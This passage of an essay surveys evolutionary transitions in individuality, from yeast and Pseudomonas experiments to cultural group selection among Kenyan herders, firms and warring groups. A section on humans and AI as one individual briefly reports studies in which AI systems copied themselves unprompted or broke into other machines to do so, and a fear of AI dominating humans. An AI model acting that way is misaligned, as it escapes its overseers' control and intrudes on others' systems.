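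Other researchers have repeated the procedure with a dairy yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, separated from baker's yeast by about 100 million years of evolution. In *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, they let ten populations settle for seven minutes a day and kept the bottom 6.7% of the liquid. Clusters appeared in all ten by the tenth round, though single-celled free-riders persisted. In *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity*, all six dairy yeast populations contained clusters after seven days, but baker's yeast took until day 19 and never formed them without the daily settling.

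A group can perform better without having become an individual. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compared snowflake yeast with floc, clumps that form when separate cells stick together as they sink. Over 24 weeks of selection, settling speed increased 12-fold in floc but only 1.3-fold in snowflake yeast. Yet a floc clump forms anew each time the cells settle, so it has no parent clump from which to inherit traits. Selection by settling is also artificial. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* describes it as a way to select for size, not to imitate any particular natural environment.

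In the yeast, the mutation also gave the groups a way to reproduce, with almost no further change needed. Rainey's group has studied a harder case in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In still liquid, oxygen runs out below the surface. Mutants that produce a glue form a floating mat with access to the air. Cells in the mat that stop making glue save resources and multiply faster, but the mat collapses if there are too many of them.

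These cheats can also leave the mat much more easily than glue-producing cells can. Rainey and Benjamin Kerr therefore proposed in 2010 that cheats might have served as the first germ line. A mat would release them, and some of their descendants would mutate back to making glue and found a new mat. Katrin Hammerschmidt, Caroline Rose and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*. They selected for mats that persisted and reproduced under two regimes. In one, mats reproduced through the cheats. In the other, they removed the cheats and started new mats from glue-producing cells.

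Where mats reproduced through cheats, selection produced a genetic switch that made cells alternate between the two forms, a simple kind of development. The mats' success at producing new mats also no longer correlated with the fitness of their individual cells. Neither change happened in the other regime. The cheats had become a working part of the group, so groups can deal with cheats without suppressing them.

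Hammerschmidt, Rose and Rainey have since qualified the second result. In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022), written with Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, they argue that a group's fitness and its cells' fitness cannot really separate when measured over the same period, because the group's descendants consist of its cells' descendants. Instead, rapid growth came to matter less to the cells' success, and the ability to switch came to matter more.

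Both experiments began with a single species. Rainey's 2023 paper reports an experiment with two partners, strains of *Pseudomonas* that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers filled 60 wells with equal mixtures, which look yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 wells furthest from yellow and used each of the others to start two new wells with about 100 cells apiece. In a control, they chose the surviving wells at random. After 35 rounds, green cells had taken over every control well because they grew slightly faster, but the selected wells stayed yellow.

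Rainey calls the wells and the transfers a scaffold. They gave the communities boundaries, reproduction and inheritance that the bacteria did not provide for themselves. Reeds in a pond could do the same for mats in nature, if each reed held one mat and cells from a healthy mat settled on reeds whose mat had died. Models suggest that under continued selection the partners would evolve ways to correct their own ratio and would then no longer need the scaffold. The colour experiment did not run long enough to show this.

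### The lineages that are missing

In *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Kristian Rönn, who also wrote the book *The Darwinian Trap*, presents the transitions as a series of victories for cooperation. He calls selection pressures that reward harming others "Darwinian demons" and those that reward mutually beneficial cooperation "Darwinian angels". His table pairs a threat with a solution at each stage. Short strands of RNA copy themselves faster than long ones and could have displaced any that carried useful information, but membranes gave the longer strands a protected space. Other genes suppress jumping genes, and immune defences fight tumours. The last row lists arms races among nations and companies as the threat, with a question mark in place of a solution.

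The major transitions fit the pattern less closely than the table suggests. Rönn attributes every one to angels suppressing demons, but snowflake yeast formed clonal groups without having to suppress defectors. His entry on viruses and bacterial defences against them concerns infection by outsiders rather than defection by members.

Rönn himself warns against taking comfort from the series. He imagines ten billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem, where mutants that use up all the resources keep appearing. If each room has a one-in-six chance of dying out per generation, about one room is left after 126 generations. Its inhabitants would see only a history of survival and conclude that life is stable. Earth may be such a room. The signs of fragility he cites are bacterial colonies that free-riders drove to extinction and the rise of oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, which poisoned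 much of the life then existing. In a comment below the essay, he says one of the best counterarguments is that no single destructive mutant is likely to kill everything if life is diverse enough.

This objection is most damaging for transitions that had to happen before anyone could ask about them. Observers with complex cells will find that such cells evolved on their planet whether the chance of this happening on a planet like Earth is 90% or one in a billion. They cannot infer from that finding alone which figure is closer to the truth.

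The timing of the transitions offers further but ambiguous evidence. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reviews the physicist Brandon Carter's argument that human origins required several steps, each unlikely in the time available. The chance of completing n such steps within time t grows roughly as tⁿ, so on the rare planets where all of them happen, the last tends to come late. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animal bodies and humans. They are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and humans appeared about 70–80% of the way through Earth's likely habitable period.

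That fits Carter's model. Mills and colleagues propose instead that each step became possible only when conditions on Earth's surface allowed it, and may have been likely from then on. A step can also look unique because every other lineage that took it has died out. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also thought the transitions could easily not have happened.

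The objection is much weaker for transitions outside human ancestry. People could exist without termites, mole rats or seaweed, so the many separate origins of colonies and multicellular bodies are evidence that such transitions are not extremely improbable. Failed attempts leave few traces, so this evidence doesn't show how often groups began to integrate and failed. Experiments can record failures as well as successes, because researchers know how many populations they started with. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, multicellular forms evolved in two of five populations of single-celled algae exposed to a predator for about 750 generations, and in none of the controls. In *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity*, algae that had evolved in thick liquid kept their multicellular life cycle through 70 generations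 back in normal liquid.

The third premise therefore holds up well for clones that gain from being large, but less well for unrelated partners. Some insects cannot live without bacteria that mothers pass to their young, but the merger behind all complex life is known to have succeeded only once, and every human descends from it. We can infer little from this evidence about how soon the next transition might come.

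### What becomes of the parts

Rainey writes that the parts progressively lose autonomy in every known transition. Genes on a chromosome no longer copy themselves separately, and most body cells leave no descendants after the body dies. On his account, one of the two microbes that formed the complex cell gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genome. Human mitochondria retain only 37 genes and cannot live outside a cell.

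Mitochondria are extremely numerous because almost every animal, plant and fungus depends on them. But they have lost nearly everything their ancestor could do as a free-living bacterium. The new individual keeps whatever serves the whole, so a part can increase its fitness and still suffer something very like the erosion of values.

### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg applied this history to AI in a 2025 opinion piece in *PNAS*, suggesting that humans and AI could form a single unit of selection. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises their proposed division of labour, in which humans provide reproduction and energy and AI handles information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this change in AI's influence on whom people meet and which jobs they get, in the way people and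 AI systems shape each other, and in growing dependence. Hochberg considers such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions also reduced the parts' autonomy and produced more stable forms of life. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) adds that the two find it hard to predict whether the change would be adaptive, and want people to steer it so as to keep their agency.

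Rainey's 2026 paper sets out three routes. In the first, where he places today's large language models, AI systems persist and improve through retraining but do not reproduce. These systems change which people thrive, and institutions might even let people have children only in partnership with a particular system. But only people would still reproduce, so this route creates no new lineage of human–AI pairs.

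In the second route, AI systems copy themselves with variation, evolve as independent lineages and form lasting partnerships with people, much as the two ancient microbes did. In the third, each child receives an AI system copied from the ones its parents used. The system need not copy itself, because a law or custom that requires the copying is enough. Both routes could produce a composite that reproduces, and Rainey regards the third as the clearest candidate.

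People also depend on crops and electricity, so dependence alone would not be evidence of a transition. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that Rainey is asking how anyone would recognise a transition, not predicting one. The pairs would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. For the third route, that means a child's AI would have to resemble its parents' AI more than other people's, and differences between AI systems would have to affect how many descendants the pairs leave. Current practice works against both conditions, because a company that sends the same update to all its users erases the differences between pairs, possibly many times before a child grows up. Evidence would be stronger still if the resemblance outlasted the law or custom that created it.

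Even a composite that met these conditions might not think or decide as one. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) treats that as a separate question, whose answer depends on how the composite is organised.

The second route requires AI systems that reproduce outside human control, and researchers disagree about how close that is. Szathmáry, who co-wrote the original list of transitions, has warned with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels about AI that undergoes Darwinian evolution. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that they overstate how near such AI is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or broke into other machines to do so, though they acknowledge that this is not yet a consequence of evolution. Szathmáry fears a transition without partnership, in which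 AI will "replace or at least dominate humans" (quoted by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research).

Companies may meet the conditions sooner than families. They already vary and compete, but Rainey notes they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were held in a portable AI system, its owners could copy the system into a new firm, which would recruit its own staff and work much like the first. Market competition would then favour the business–AI composites that produced the most faithful copies. Researchers could test for this by checking whether new firms resemble the firm that supplied their AI, and whether some kinds of firm leave more such descendants than others. Rainey expects these firms would select, train and keep people according to how well they followed the AI's routines.

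## Cultural group selection in human societies

One society's customs can replace another's, even though human societies do not produce offspring the way beehives do. In the nineteenth century the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, expanded by conquering their neighbours, the Dinka. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly attributed their success to their customs of bride-price, the payment from a groom's family to the bride's. These customs led the Nuer to trace descent further back than the Dinka did, so they could mobilise more fighters. The Nuer won more often and took defeated Dinka into their own tribes, so a Dinka family could survive a defeat and leave many descendants who lived as Nuer.

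Cultural group selection occurs when norms and institutions spread because the groups that hold them grow, conquer other groups, attract members or are imitated. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) set out the evidence for it in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, which the journal published with comments from supporters and critics. The optimistic reply needs a process like this because punishment can stabilise harmful norms as easily as helpful ones.

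### How groups stay different

Selection between groups requires lasting differences between them, and migration reduces genetic differences. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another carry a gene, and the groups exchange a tenth of their members each generation. The gap of 60 percentage points then shrinks by a fifth each generation, to about 6 points after ten.

Cultural differences can survive the same exchange because migrants can change their ways. People often adopt what most people around them do, which researchers call conformist learning. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of the other follow some practice, and each young person observes three random members of their group and copies the majority. Exchanging a tenth of the members brings the groups to 74% and 26%, but conformist learning then takes them to 83% and 17%, further apart than they started. If exchange and learning keep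 alternating, the groups settle at about 94% and 6%.

Punishment keeps groups different even if nobody is inclined to conform, because it gives newcomers a reason to follow local rules. Dialect and other markers of group membership also help. Richerson and colleagues cite experiments in which preschool children preferred to learn from people with their own accent. Institutions are also hard to copy from outside. Outsiders rarely see all the rules working together, insiders may not be able to explain them, and one person cannot try out a rule that works only when many people follow it.

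But conformity also holds back new forms of cooperation, so it can explain why groups stay different but not how any of them came to cooperate. Under the majority-of-three rule, if 10% of people follow a helpful practice, fewer than 3% will follow it in the next generation. *Why humans might help strangers* cites models in which conformist learning undermines helping, and others in which nonconformists do better than conformists.

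### Conquest, migration and imitation

A norm can spread between groups in three ways. Groups that hold it may grow faster, split more often or defeat their rivals, as the Nuer did. People may move to groups where life is better. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, participants readily moved from groups that could not punish free-riders to groups that could. Groups may also copy more successful ones. British firms made the first synthetic dyes, but German firms lobbied provincial governments to support research chemists at universities, hired the chemists' students and set up the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 German firms dominated the world market. British and American firms, universities and governments later copied the German system on a large scale.

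How a practice spreads between groups depends partly on whether outsiders can see it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, which is about groups of fishers who hold coastal territories, gives two hypothetical examples. If a group uses radios, its neighbours can see the antennas on its boats and imitate it. Outsiders can't see a good bookkeeping system, but it can still spread if groups without one tend to fail.

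In his comment, *The disunity of cultural group selection*, Olivier Morin objected that the three routes have little in common. He argued that differential growth can favour real sacrifice for the group, because people are born into their groups rather than choosing them. People who migrate or imitate want to be better off, so these routes favour arrangements that benefit everyone who takes part, which need not produce altruism. Richerson and colleagues replied that people who adopt a foreign institution can see its results but not everything that produces them, so they may also acquire habits of self-sacrifice. They did not object to treating the three routes as separate processes.

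Morin's objection does little harm to the optimistic reply, which needs helpful norms to replace harmful ones but doesn't need self-sacrifice. Migration and imitation may support that reply best, since people choose what looks better to them, whereas growth and conquest favour whatever produces more people or more victories. The Shakers, a celibate religious community in the United States, had 6,000 members in the mid-nineteenth century, as Randolph Nesse noted in another comment, and only one small community remains. The Hutterites, who live communally in North America, have grown quickly because their norms favour large families and few members leave. Differences in birth rates, rather than conversions, also drove most of the change in the relative size of American Protestant churches during the twentieth century.

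### The case in five parts

Richerson and colleagues asked five questions. Do people pass on culture faithfully enough for it to evolve? Do they pass on social norms in this way? Do groups differ enough for selection to act on the differences? Do groups compete, and do the results depend on their culture? Does cultural group selection explain some human traits better than other theories do? They answered yes to all five and said that a "no" to any of them would mean looking for other explanations.

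The evidence that customs are inherited comes from children and from history. Children copy all of an adult's actions, including pointless ones, while chimpanzees tend to copy only those that lead to a reward. Children also pick up rules early and apply them rigidly. Over longer periods, customs often follow lines of descent. A study of 47 traits in 277 African societies found that customs of family and kinship were strongly associated with language group, which indicates shared ancestry, while house types and the division of labour between the sexes spread readily between unrelated neighbours. These patterns show that customs can last for many generations, but the same patterns would appear without competition between groups.

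Researchers measure differences between groups with F_ST, a statistic from genetics, shortened here to F. It is the share of the total variation in a trait that lies between groups. F is 0 if the groups have the same mix and 1 if everyone in one group has the trait and nobody in the other does. In the earlier example of two groups of ten, F is 0.36, the same as the assortment r.

Suppose that a trait puts its holders at a disadvantage c compared with other members of their group, and that a group's average payoff is higher by G when everyone has the trait than when nobody does. Rearranging the Price equation shows that the trait spreads when

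G/c > (1 − F)/F.

In the earlier example G was 4 and c was 1, so the ratio of G to c was well above the threshold of about 1.8. The threshold rises steeply as groups become more similar, reaching 9 when F is 0.1 and 99 when F is 0.01.

In 2009, Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries, using the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, for the cultural data. They found that F was about ten times as large for culture as for genes. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) measured cultural differences among herding peoples in northern Kenya, whose way of life is closer to that of most past societies. The table lists their figures with one genetic comparison and one from opinion polls. The last column is calculated from the formula.

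| Groups compared | Trait | F | G/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo (largest value) | Genes | 0.002 | 499 |
| Clans or territorial sections within one Kenyan people | Norms | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 to 16 |
| Different Kenyan peoples | Norms | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10 to 4 |
| Saudi Arabia and Lebanon | Opinion on clergy in politics | 0.612 | 0.6 |

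Peoples therefore differ much more in culture than in genes, which gives selection between them more variation to act on, but clans of the same people differ little in culture. When a group enforces a norm, violators gain nothing, so any benefit to the group is enough for selection between groups to favor the norm.

Critics questioned what such figures mean. Ruth Mace and Antonio Silva pointed out that attitudes to abortion, one of the survey topics, have little to do with cooperation. Richerson and colleagues replied that other questions did concern sacrifices for public goods, such as paying taxes, and that selection between groups can act on any trait. Robert Ross and Quentin Atkinson argued that culture may change gradually from place to place, in which case two distant samples will differ even if no boundary separates them. They had analysed 700 versions of a folktale from 31 European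 groups and found that 9.1% of the variation was between groups. When they included geographic distance in the analysis, it explained 6.6% of the variation and group boundaries explained 3.7%.

The defenders answered that a gradient is also a kind of group structure and that F can be calculated for any way of dividing people up. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because selection between groups requires groups that succeed or fail as units, and drawing a line across a gradual change does not create two such groups.

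Richerson and colleagues cite evidence from New Guinea that groups do succeed and fail in this way. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare there to estimate how often groups died out or adopted the winners' ways. At those rates, a trait that helped its group would take 500 to 1,000 years, or 20 to 40 generations of 25 years, to spread to most groups in a region. The past 10,000 years, in which societies grew from tribes to states, are long enough for ten to twenty such changes, one after another. But an institution that spreads within a lifetime must spread in some other way, such as imitation. The researchers also did not follow any particular trait, so their estimate shows only how fast a helpful trait could spread.

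The last argument for cultural group selection is that some human traits, including language, punishment and religion, look designed to serve groups. One study of more than 800 American communes over 200 years found that those with more demanding rituals tended to last longer. These rituals may keep out people who would take advantage of the others, but unusually committed members might also make a commune both stricter and longer-lived.

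Richerson and colleagues also propose that norms changed human genes. If groups punished or shunned rule-breakers, people who learned and followed rules more easily would have left more children. Biologists have found good examples of culture changing genes, such as the spread of adults' ability to digest milk among dairying peoples. Richerson and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that they had no comparable evidence for genes that affect behaviour.

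### Herders in northern Kenya

The Turkana, about a million herders in northern Kenya, have no central authority but organise large raids to steal cattle from other peoples. Sarah Mathew and Boyd reported in 2011 that the average raid involved 315 men, and some up to a thousand. Most raiders were not close kin, and they came from many parts of Turkana territory. Each man would be safer if he hung back and let the others fight, but his age mates beat and fine cowards. When the researchers described imaginary raids, Turkana men approved of stealing from other peoples and condemned stealing from other Turkana, even though their own territory would share the spoils either way.

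These norms benefit the Turkana as a whole, as cultural group selection would predict, but this alone does not show how the norms arose. Handley and Mathew therefore tested a more specific prediction, that the reach of cooperative norms should come to match the boundaries between culturally different groups. To explain why, they imagine one population whose norm forbids stealing livestock from anybody who follows the same norm, and another whose norm forbids stealing only from relatives. Punishment can stabilise either norm, but the population with the wider rule loses less to theft among its own members, so it should grow faster or attract more migrants and imitators.

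The study covered the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. To measure cultural differences, the researchers asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about proper behaviour. They also described 16 situations in which someone helped, refused to help, harmed or spared a stranger, and asked whether that person had acted rightly. Depending on the participant, the stranger came from the same clan, another clan of the same people or a neighbouring people. For Turkana participants, the stranger could also come from the same or another territorial section.

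People endorsed cooperation less often when the stranger's group was more culturally different from their own. In the statistical model, raising F from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the chance that a participant would endorse the cooperative act. Geographic distance had no significant effect.

The two measures had a correlation of 0.93, however, so the analysis had little information with which to separate their effects. Almost everyone who judged how to treat a neighbouring people was also assigned the same F, an average over all pairs of peoples. The study therefore mainly compares strangers from the same people with strangers from another, and many things besides culture differ between the two, including shared identity and a history of raids. Conflict might also cause cultural differences, if people learn less from those they fight. Handley and Mathew's finding about raiding norms partly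 answers the concern about distance. These norms were the best predictor of cooperation, and differences in them were less closely correlated with distance, at 0.63. All these results concern what people said was right, which may differ from what they would do.

### Competition between firms

The theory also applies to modern firms. Firms differ in their customs, new employees learn those customs, and firms whose staff work badly together may fail. *The origins of human prosociality* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018) used surveys of generalised trust, the belief that most people can be trusted, to test whether competition between firms makes workers more trusting.

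In the study's survey data, workers were more trusting when their firms faced more competition, trust rose in states where competition increased, and it rose among people who moved to more competitive industries. The last result makes it less likely that competitive industries simply attract people who are already trusting. Handley and Mathew described the study as the most direct support yet for cultural group selection.

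Francois and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which participants decided how much to give to a common pool that their group would share. In the competitive version, a group received its share only if it had contributed at least as much as another group chosen at random. Participants in this version contributed more in every round than those in the standard version, and their contributions did not decline as the game went on. Afterwards, they also reported more trust in people generally.

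Selfish people could behave in this way too, because competition between groups can make contributing the better choice for each person. In the game from the 16 cities, each player has 20 tokens, and each token contributed returns 0.4 to every member of the group. Suppose your three partners give 10 each and the rival group gives 40 in total. If you also give 10, your group ties and you end up with 10 + 16 = 26 tokens. If you give nothing, your group loses and you keep only your 20. Without the rival group, you would have 26 if you gave 10 and 32 if you gave nothing.

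*Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports a similar effect even when players changed groups every round, and attributes it to competition aligning individual and group interests. Average earnings also rose, whereas in many experiments with punishment, the losses from punishing outweigh the gains from cooperation.

None of this required a less cooperative group to disappear or to copy a better one. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* distinguishes direct contests between groups from differences in growth and from copying, and notes that only direct contests should change people's behavior while competition is under way. The survey results might also reflect workers who cooperate because their jobs depend on the firm's survival. The study is therefore stronger evidence that competition between groups can increase cooperation within them than that selection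 causes the increase.

The effect of competition also depends on whether people compete within their group or against other groups. In the experiments reported in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, one person entrusted money to another, who decided how much to return. Both kinds of competition led people to entrust more, but competition within groups also led recipients to return less. A firm that sets its employees against one another could therefore make them more trusting but less trustworthy. According to a literature review in *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange*, published in August 2026, researchers still disagree about whether market competition strengthens or erodes cooperative behaviour, and the outcome depends on the institutions around the market.

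### The case for an evolved psychology

In *The sketch is blank*, Max Krasnow and Andrew Delton rejected the 2016 case outright. They applied George Williams's rule about group adaptations and found that the evidence fell short. They argued that the theory had yielded no new predictions in thirty years, and that its supporters had redescribed familiar facts about human speech, punishment and worship in the theory's terms. They also argued that supporters had mistaken ordinary cultural change for selection between groups.

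Their alternative starts from the idea that human minds evolved because they helped individuals in small groups. These minds respond to circumstances, so people are more aggressive where aggression benefits them and share where sharing reduces risk. People in different places will therefore behave differently even if they haven't inherited different norms. Large institutions can draw on the same responses, as police forces do with a psychology of personal aggression that is older than any state, just as cheesecake appeals to tastes that evolved before it existed. In *Ultrasociality without group selection*, Krasnow added that much of this psychology seems to be universal, including among people who do not farm, so it probably did not originate in competition between farming societies.

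Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd answered that such responses increase the scope for cultural group selection. If people cooperate more when they feel secure, a society whose norms stabilise families and protect the poor will produce more cooperative people and may therefore do better than its rivals. They also argued that psychology alone does not explain why societies, even those with similar living conditions, differ in which behaviour earns a good reputation. A good reputation may depend on courage in battle in one society and on keeping a food taboo in another.

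The complaint about predictions is weaker now that the Kenyan and firm studies have both tested predictions that could have failed. But people's tendency to favour familiar groups, or to respond to incentives, could explain much of what the studies found.

Shakti Lamba challenged the theory with field data from the Pahari Korwa, a people in rural India. She had villagers in 14 communities play public goods games for substantial sums of money, and found little sign that they copied either successful players or the majority. They were also less likely to copy more generous behaviour. In studies of up to 21 villages, cooperation varied widely within this one people, partly with village size and players' age and sex. People in larger villages also took more salt for themselves from a shared supply. Lamba concluded that researchers who sample only one or a few communities per society may mistake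 the effects of local circumstances for cultural norms. Her criticism applies to the experiment on antisocial punishment, which used students from one city for most of the societies it compared.

The Kenyan study partly answers this criticism, because it sampled several clans from each people and found much smaller differences between clans than between peoples. But it measured agreement with norms, whereas Lamba measured what people did with money and salt. Both results could be correct if people in a society agree about what is right but act on it to different degrees. Surveys of norms would then overstate the differences in behaviour that selection between groups can act on.

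### Self-interest and bargaining

A different objection is that people choose their institutions for their own benefit. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete but doubts that conformity, or a readiness to punish anyone who breaks any norm, keeps them different. He reads the evidence as showing that people judge norms by what they gain from them, rather than simply adopting the norms they find, and then design and change institutions to suit themselves. If so, a helpful institution may exist because a group's members negotiated it or a powerful faction imposed it, even if no rival group failed.

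Handley and Mathew replied by pointing to Turkana cattle raids, which cause half of all deaths among adult men in one part of Turkana territory. Herders know how much they would gain from peace with their neighbours, and elders periodically try to negotiate it. Yet Turkana norms encourage raids on other peoples while protecting nearly a million other Turkana. If people adopted whatever norms benefited them, Handley and Mathew argue, the protection should extend to neighbours who use the same pastures. Competition between cultural groups would explain why it covers only other Turkana.

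Bargaining between groups is harder than this reply implies. Each group may prefer peace to mutual raids but still gain most by raiding a neighbour that keeps the peace, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. The Turkana can punish one another for breaking a rule, but no higher authority can punish them or the Samburu for breaking a treaty. Self-interest could therefore produce the same boundary.

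Bargaining may have shaped some norms, such as those of the Rendille. They endorsed cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although the other clan is culturally closer to them. The Rendille are fewer and militarily weaker than the Samburu, and depend on good relations with them. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have settled on these norms by deliberation. Good relations could still help the Rendille survive as a group, so selection between groups may also favour a norm that people chose for their own reasons.

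## Cooperation within groups and conflict between them

The Turkana keep the peace among nearly a million herders but raid the cattle of other peoples. This points to the main structural objection to the optimistic reply, which is that selection between groups works only if some rival groups grow while others shrink, die out or give up their ways. Cooperation may therefore shift ruthless competition from individuals to tribes or states without ending it.

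*Moloch and multi-level selection*, a blog post answering Scott Alexander, gives the example of a war between Athens and a selfish Sparta. The Spartan generals can't agree on a battle plan, so Athens wins and the whole Spartan tribe dies. The Athenians then spend a thousand years restraining competition among themselves, until the fiercer Macedonians overwhelm them. The post concludes that altruism is a natural adaptation and that, apart from a few existential threats, people need not worry much. But in this example cooperation wins by wiping out the Spartans, and it does not save the Athenians later.

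Groups can also compete without violence, since people may move to a better-run group or copy it. The strength of the objection therefore depends partly on how much human cooperation came from war.

### Parochial altruism

Parochial altruism combines self-sacrifice for one's own group with hostility to outsiders. Both traits seem to put individuals at a disadvantage, since altruists give up resources or safety for others, and people who shun outsiders miss out on trade and on help in bad years. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) uses a simulation to show how the two traits could still have spread together among early humans. People in the model inherit the traits separately, so a person can have both traits, only one, or neither.

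| | Tolerant of outsiders | Parochial |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | Contributes to the group, trades with outsiders, does not fight | Contributes to the group, shuns outsiders, fights |
| **Non-altruist** | Contributes nothing, trades with outsiders, does not fight | Contributes nothing, shuns outsiders, does not fight |

In peacetime both altruism and hostility lower a person's payoff. An altruist gives up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. When two groups deal with each other, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, or 0.026 if all 26 are tolerant, while a parochial person gains nothing from outsiders.

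Each group meets one other group every generation. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the product of the two groups' shares of tolerant members, so it is 81% if both groups are 90% tolerant and 25% if both are half tolerant. A hostile meeting turns into war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger side wins, it also kills a fraction of the surviving losers equal to 2.5 times the difference in shares of parochial altruists, and its children fill the empty places. Otherwise the war is a draw.

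If parochial altruists make up 60% of one group and 40% of another, and everyone else is a tolerant non-altruist, the chance of war is about 15%. If the stronger group wins, it loses about 8% of its members and the weaker group loses about 53%. In both groups, parochial altruists die at a higher rate than the other members. But if children take after their parents, parochial altruists rise from 50% to nearly 52% of the two groups combined once the winners' children have replaced the dead. The logic is the same as in the earlier example of two groups of ten, except that killing takes the place of faster breeding.

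Neither altruism nor parochialism can spread like this alone. Tolerant altruists don't fight, and their generosity brings their group no extra descendants, because Choi and Bowles's model holds the size of each group fixed. Parochial non-altruists provoke hostility but won't risk their lives in the fighting. Altruism spreads only when altruists help their group win wars, which requires people hostile enough to start them. Even then, a fighter would leave more offspring by becoming tolerant or refusing to fight, despite the greater risk that the group would lose.

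Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups in which a quarter of each generation migrated. The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people were altruists, about 15% were parochial, and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, both shares were about 85%, three-quarters of meetings were hostile, and 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. A population could pass from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Larger groups and more migration made parochial altruists rarer, and heavier losses among the defeated made them more common.

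Tolerant altruists, who cooperate at home and deal peacefully with outsiders, were rare in both conditions. Their rarity counts against the optimistic reply, though it partly reflects how Choi and Bowles built the model. To isolate the effect of war, they left out another way altruism can spread, in which altruistic groups produce more offspring and send out more emigrants. Their result therefore shows that war could have favoured altruism, but doesn't establish that war was necessary for it. They also acknowledge that nobody has found the genes they assumed, and that teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders.

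### How many early humans died in war

Whether conflict between groups favored cooperation within them depends on how deadly early conflicts were. *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles, 2009) compiles 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic estimates of the share of hunter-gatherer deaths caused by war. The average was 14% in each set.

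To turn deaths into selection, Bowles treated war as a contest in which the losing group disappears and the winner doubles and splits in two. Let d be the share of deaths due to war, and let v measure how strongly a larger share of altruists raises a group's chance of winning. Half the groups that fight lose, so a group fights with probability 2d in each generation. Each extra percentage point of altruists then raises its expected size in the next generation by 4dv per cent. If groups are large, the greatest loss of fitness that an altruist can bear while altruism still spreads is

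c* = 4dv × F/(1 − F),

where F is again the share of variation that lies between groups, in this case genetic variation. This is the condition from the previous section with victory in war as the group's gain.

Bowles applied the formula to three neighbouring peoples in Arnhem Land, northern Australia, with F = 0.04 and v = 2.

| People | Deaths due to war | Greatest loss an altruist can bear |
|---|---|---|
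| Murngin | 20.7% | 6.9% |
| Tiwi | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 1.5% |

A loss of 3% is substantial. Without competition between groups, it would reduce altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in about 150 generations.

The result is only as reliable as the estimates of v and F. Bowles concedes that nobody can measure v for hunter-gatherers, and halving v halves every figure in the last column. F matters even more. If war causes 14% of deaths, altruism could spread at a loss of up to 9% with his median F of 0.075, but only up to 0.2% with the F of 0.002 cited in the previous section for neighbouring Congolese peoples. Norms differ between groups far more than genes do, so the argument is stronger for culture, as Bowles notes.

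The figures for deaths are also uncertain. They range from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46% at one Nubian cemetery, with 3% at another site nearby. Highly mobile foragers seldom buried their dead, archaeologists may be readier to publish signs of violence than their absence, and a skeleton often can't show whether the killer came from inside or outside the group. But counts based on skeletons also miss many killings, since fewer than a third of the arrow wounds that US Army surgeons treated during the Indian Wars involved bone.

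Researchers disagree about how old war is. Glowacki, in *Myths About the Evolution of War*, writes that some regard it as ancient and probably a force in human evolution, while others regard it as recent. The first camp often cites lethal attacks between groups of chimpanzees, and the second cites the lack of them among bonobos, which are equally close relatives of humans. Bowles thinks lethal conflict may have been frequent enough to support costly altruism, but adds that this does not prove it did.

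### War and the growth of states

Historical records are much better for large states. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues proposed that intense warfare spread the institutions that hold millions of people together, such as professional bureaucracies and religions open to every ethnic group. They call these institutions "ultrasocial" traits. Such institutions tend to decay unless something favours them, because a province may gain by shirking its duties to the central government.

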